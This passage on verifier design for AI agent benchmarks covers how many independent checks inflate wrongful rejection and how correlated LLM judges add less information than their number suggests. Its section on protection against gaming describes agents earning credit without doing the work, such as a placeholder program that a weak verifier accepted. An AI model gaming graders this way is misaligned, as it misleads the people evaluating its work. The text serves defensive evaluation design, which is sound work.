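Even accurate checks can make a poor verifier when there are many of them. Suppose each of n checks wrongly fails correct work with probability q, and their errors are independent. Correct work passes one check with probability 1 − q and all n with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so a verifier that requires every check to pass wrongly rejects it with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

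If a task has 36 checks, about the average number of criteria for a JobBench task, and each independently wrongly fails correct work 2% of the time, the chance that correct work fails at least one check is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%. An agent that was right 60% of the time would fully pass only about 29% of the time. To keep wrongful rejections below 5%, each check could err only about once in 700 cases.

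Other combining rules reduce this problem, but they also let more wrong work through. The last column assumes that the work has a serious fault, that only one of the 36 checks can detect it, and that this check does.

| Rule | Effect on correct work | Effect on work with one serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 checks must pass | 52% rejected | Always rejected |
| At least 35 must pass | 16% rejected | 49% accepted |
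| Four key checks act as gates | 8% rejected | Rejected if a gate covers the fault |
| Equal average of all 36 | Loses 2% of the credit on average | Loses about 3% more |

The last row shows the same dilution that Shi and colleagues found in 13 of their verifiers. Gating on a few essential facts, as they recommend, is usually the best choice because the designer can test four checks much more thoroughly than 36.

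*Veritas* shows why adding checks can make a verifier worse. When the researchers removed the nine writing principles but kept the evidence list and the rule library, the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work. Its kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.787 to 0.250, below the 0.563 that the same coding agent scored with no help.

### When errors are correlated

The 52% assumes that the errors are independent. The verifier would reject only 2% of correct work if all 36 checks erred on the same attempts, and 72% if no two ever did. Real checks often share a cause of error, such as software that fails to extract a chart, so calculating the overall rate from individual error rates as if they were independent can be badly wrong. It is safer to run many correct deliverables through the whole verifier and count how many it rejects.

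Correlation has the opposite effect when several judges vote on the same question, because a vote corrects mistakes only if the judges make different ones. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges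 agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

People disagree on many of the items, so precise rubric criteria may produce fewer shared errors. But Kohli found a similar effect when the models chose the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that differences in model family or prompt style didn't explain the shared errors.

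A different source of evidence is therefore likely to help more than another judge. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) mentions a system that consults a logic solver when five models split three to two. In the invoice task, if the judges disagree about whether the note gives the right total, a database query can settle it.

### Protection against gaming

An agent may also get credit without doing the work, whether or not it intends to deceive. The designer should keep references and hidden tests where the agent can't reach them, and add them only after the agent has stopped. Grading should run in a clean environment, with software and records that the agent couldn't have changed.

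The verifier should also recompute results from the submitted work wherever it can. Shi and colleagues recommend this and use resemblance to a reference file only as a secondary check. They also merge criteria that give credit for the same figure in a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck. Recomputing also catches work that only looks complete. In one TB-Science task, an agent must write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from sensor signals. A verifier from an ordinary harness checked only that the answers were valid positions, so it accepted the untouched placeholder program. The verifier from Veritas simulated damage at three known points and rejected the placeholder.

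Shi and colleagues distinguish whether a verifier can be gamed from whether a particular agent gamed it. The designer can answer the first question by testing the verifier, but needs evidence from the agent's trajectory to answer the second, because a weak rubric doesn't prove that an agent cheated.

A verifier that rejects nearly every attack may also reject valid work. On the state tasks in *VerifierBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the attacks but only 23.0% of the valid work. After tightening a verifier against gaming, the designer should therefore run it on the valid variants again. Correct work can also fail because a clean grading environment lacks a font or software package that the agent was allowed to install.
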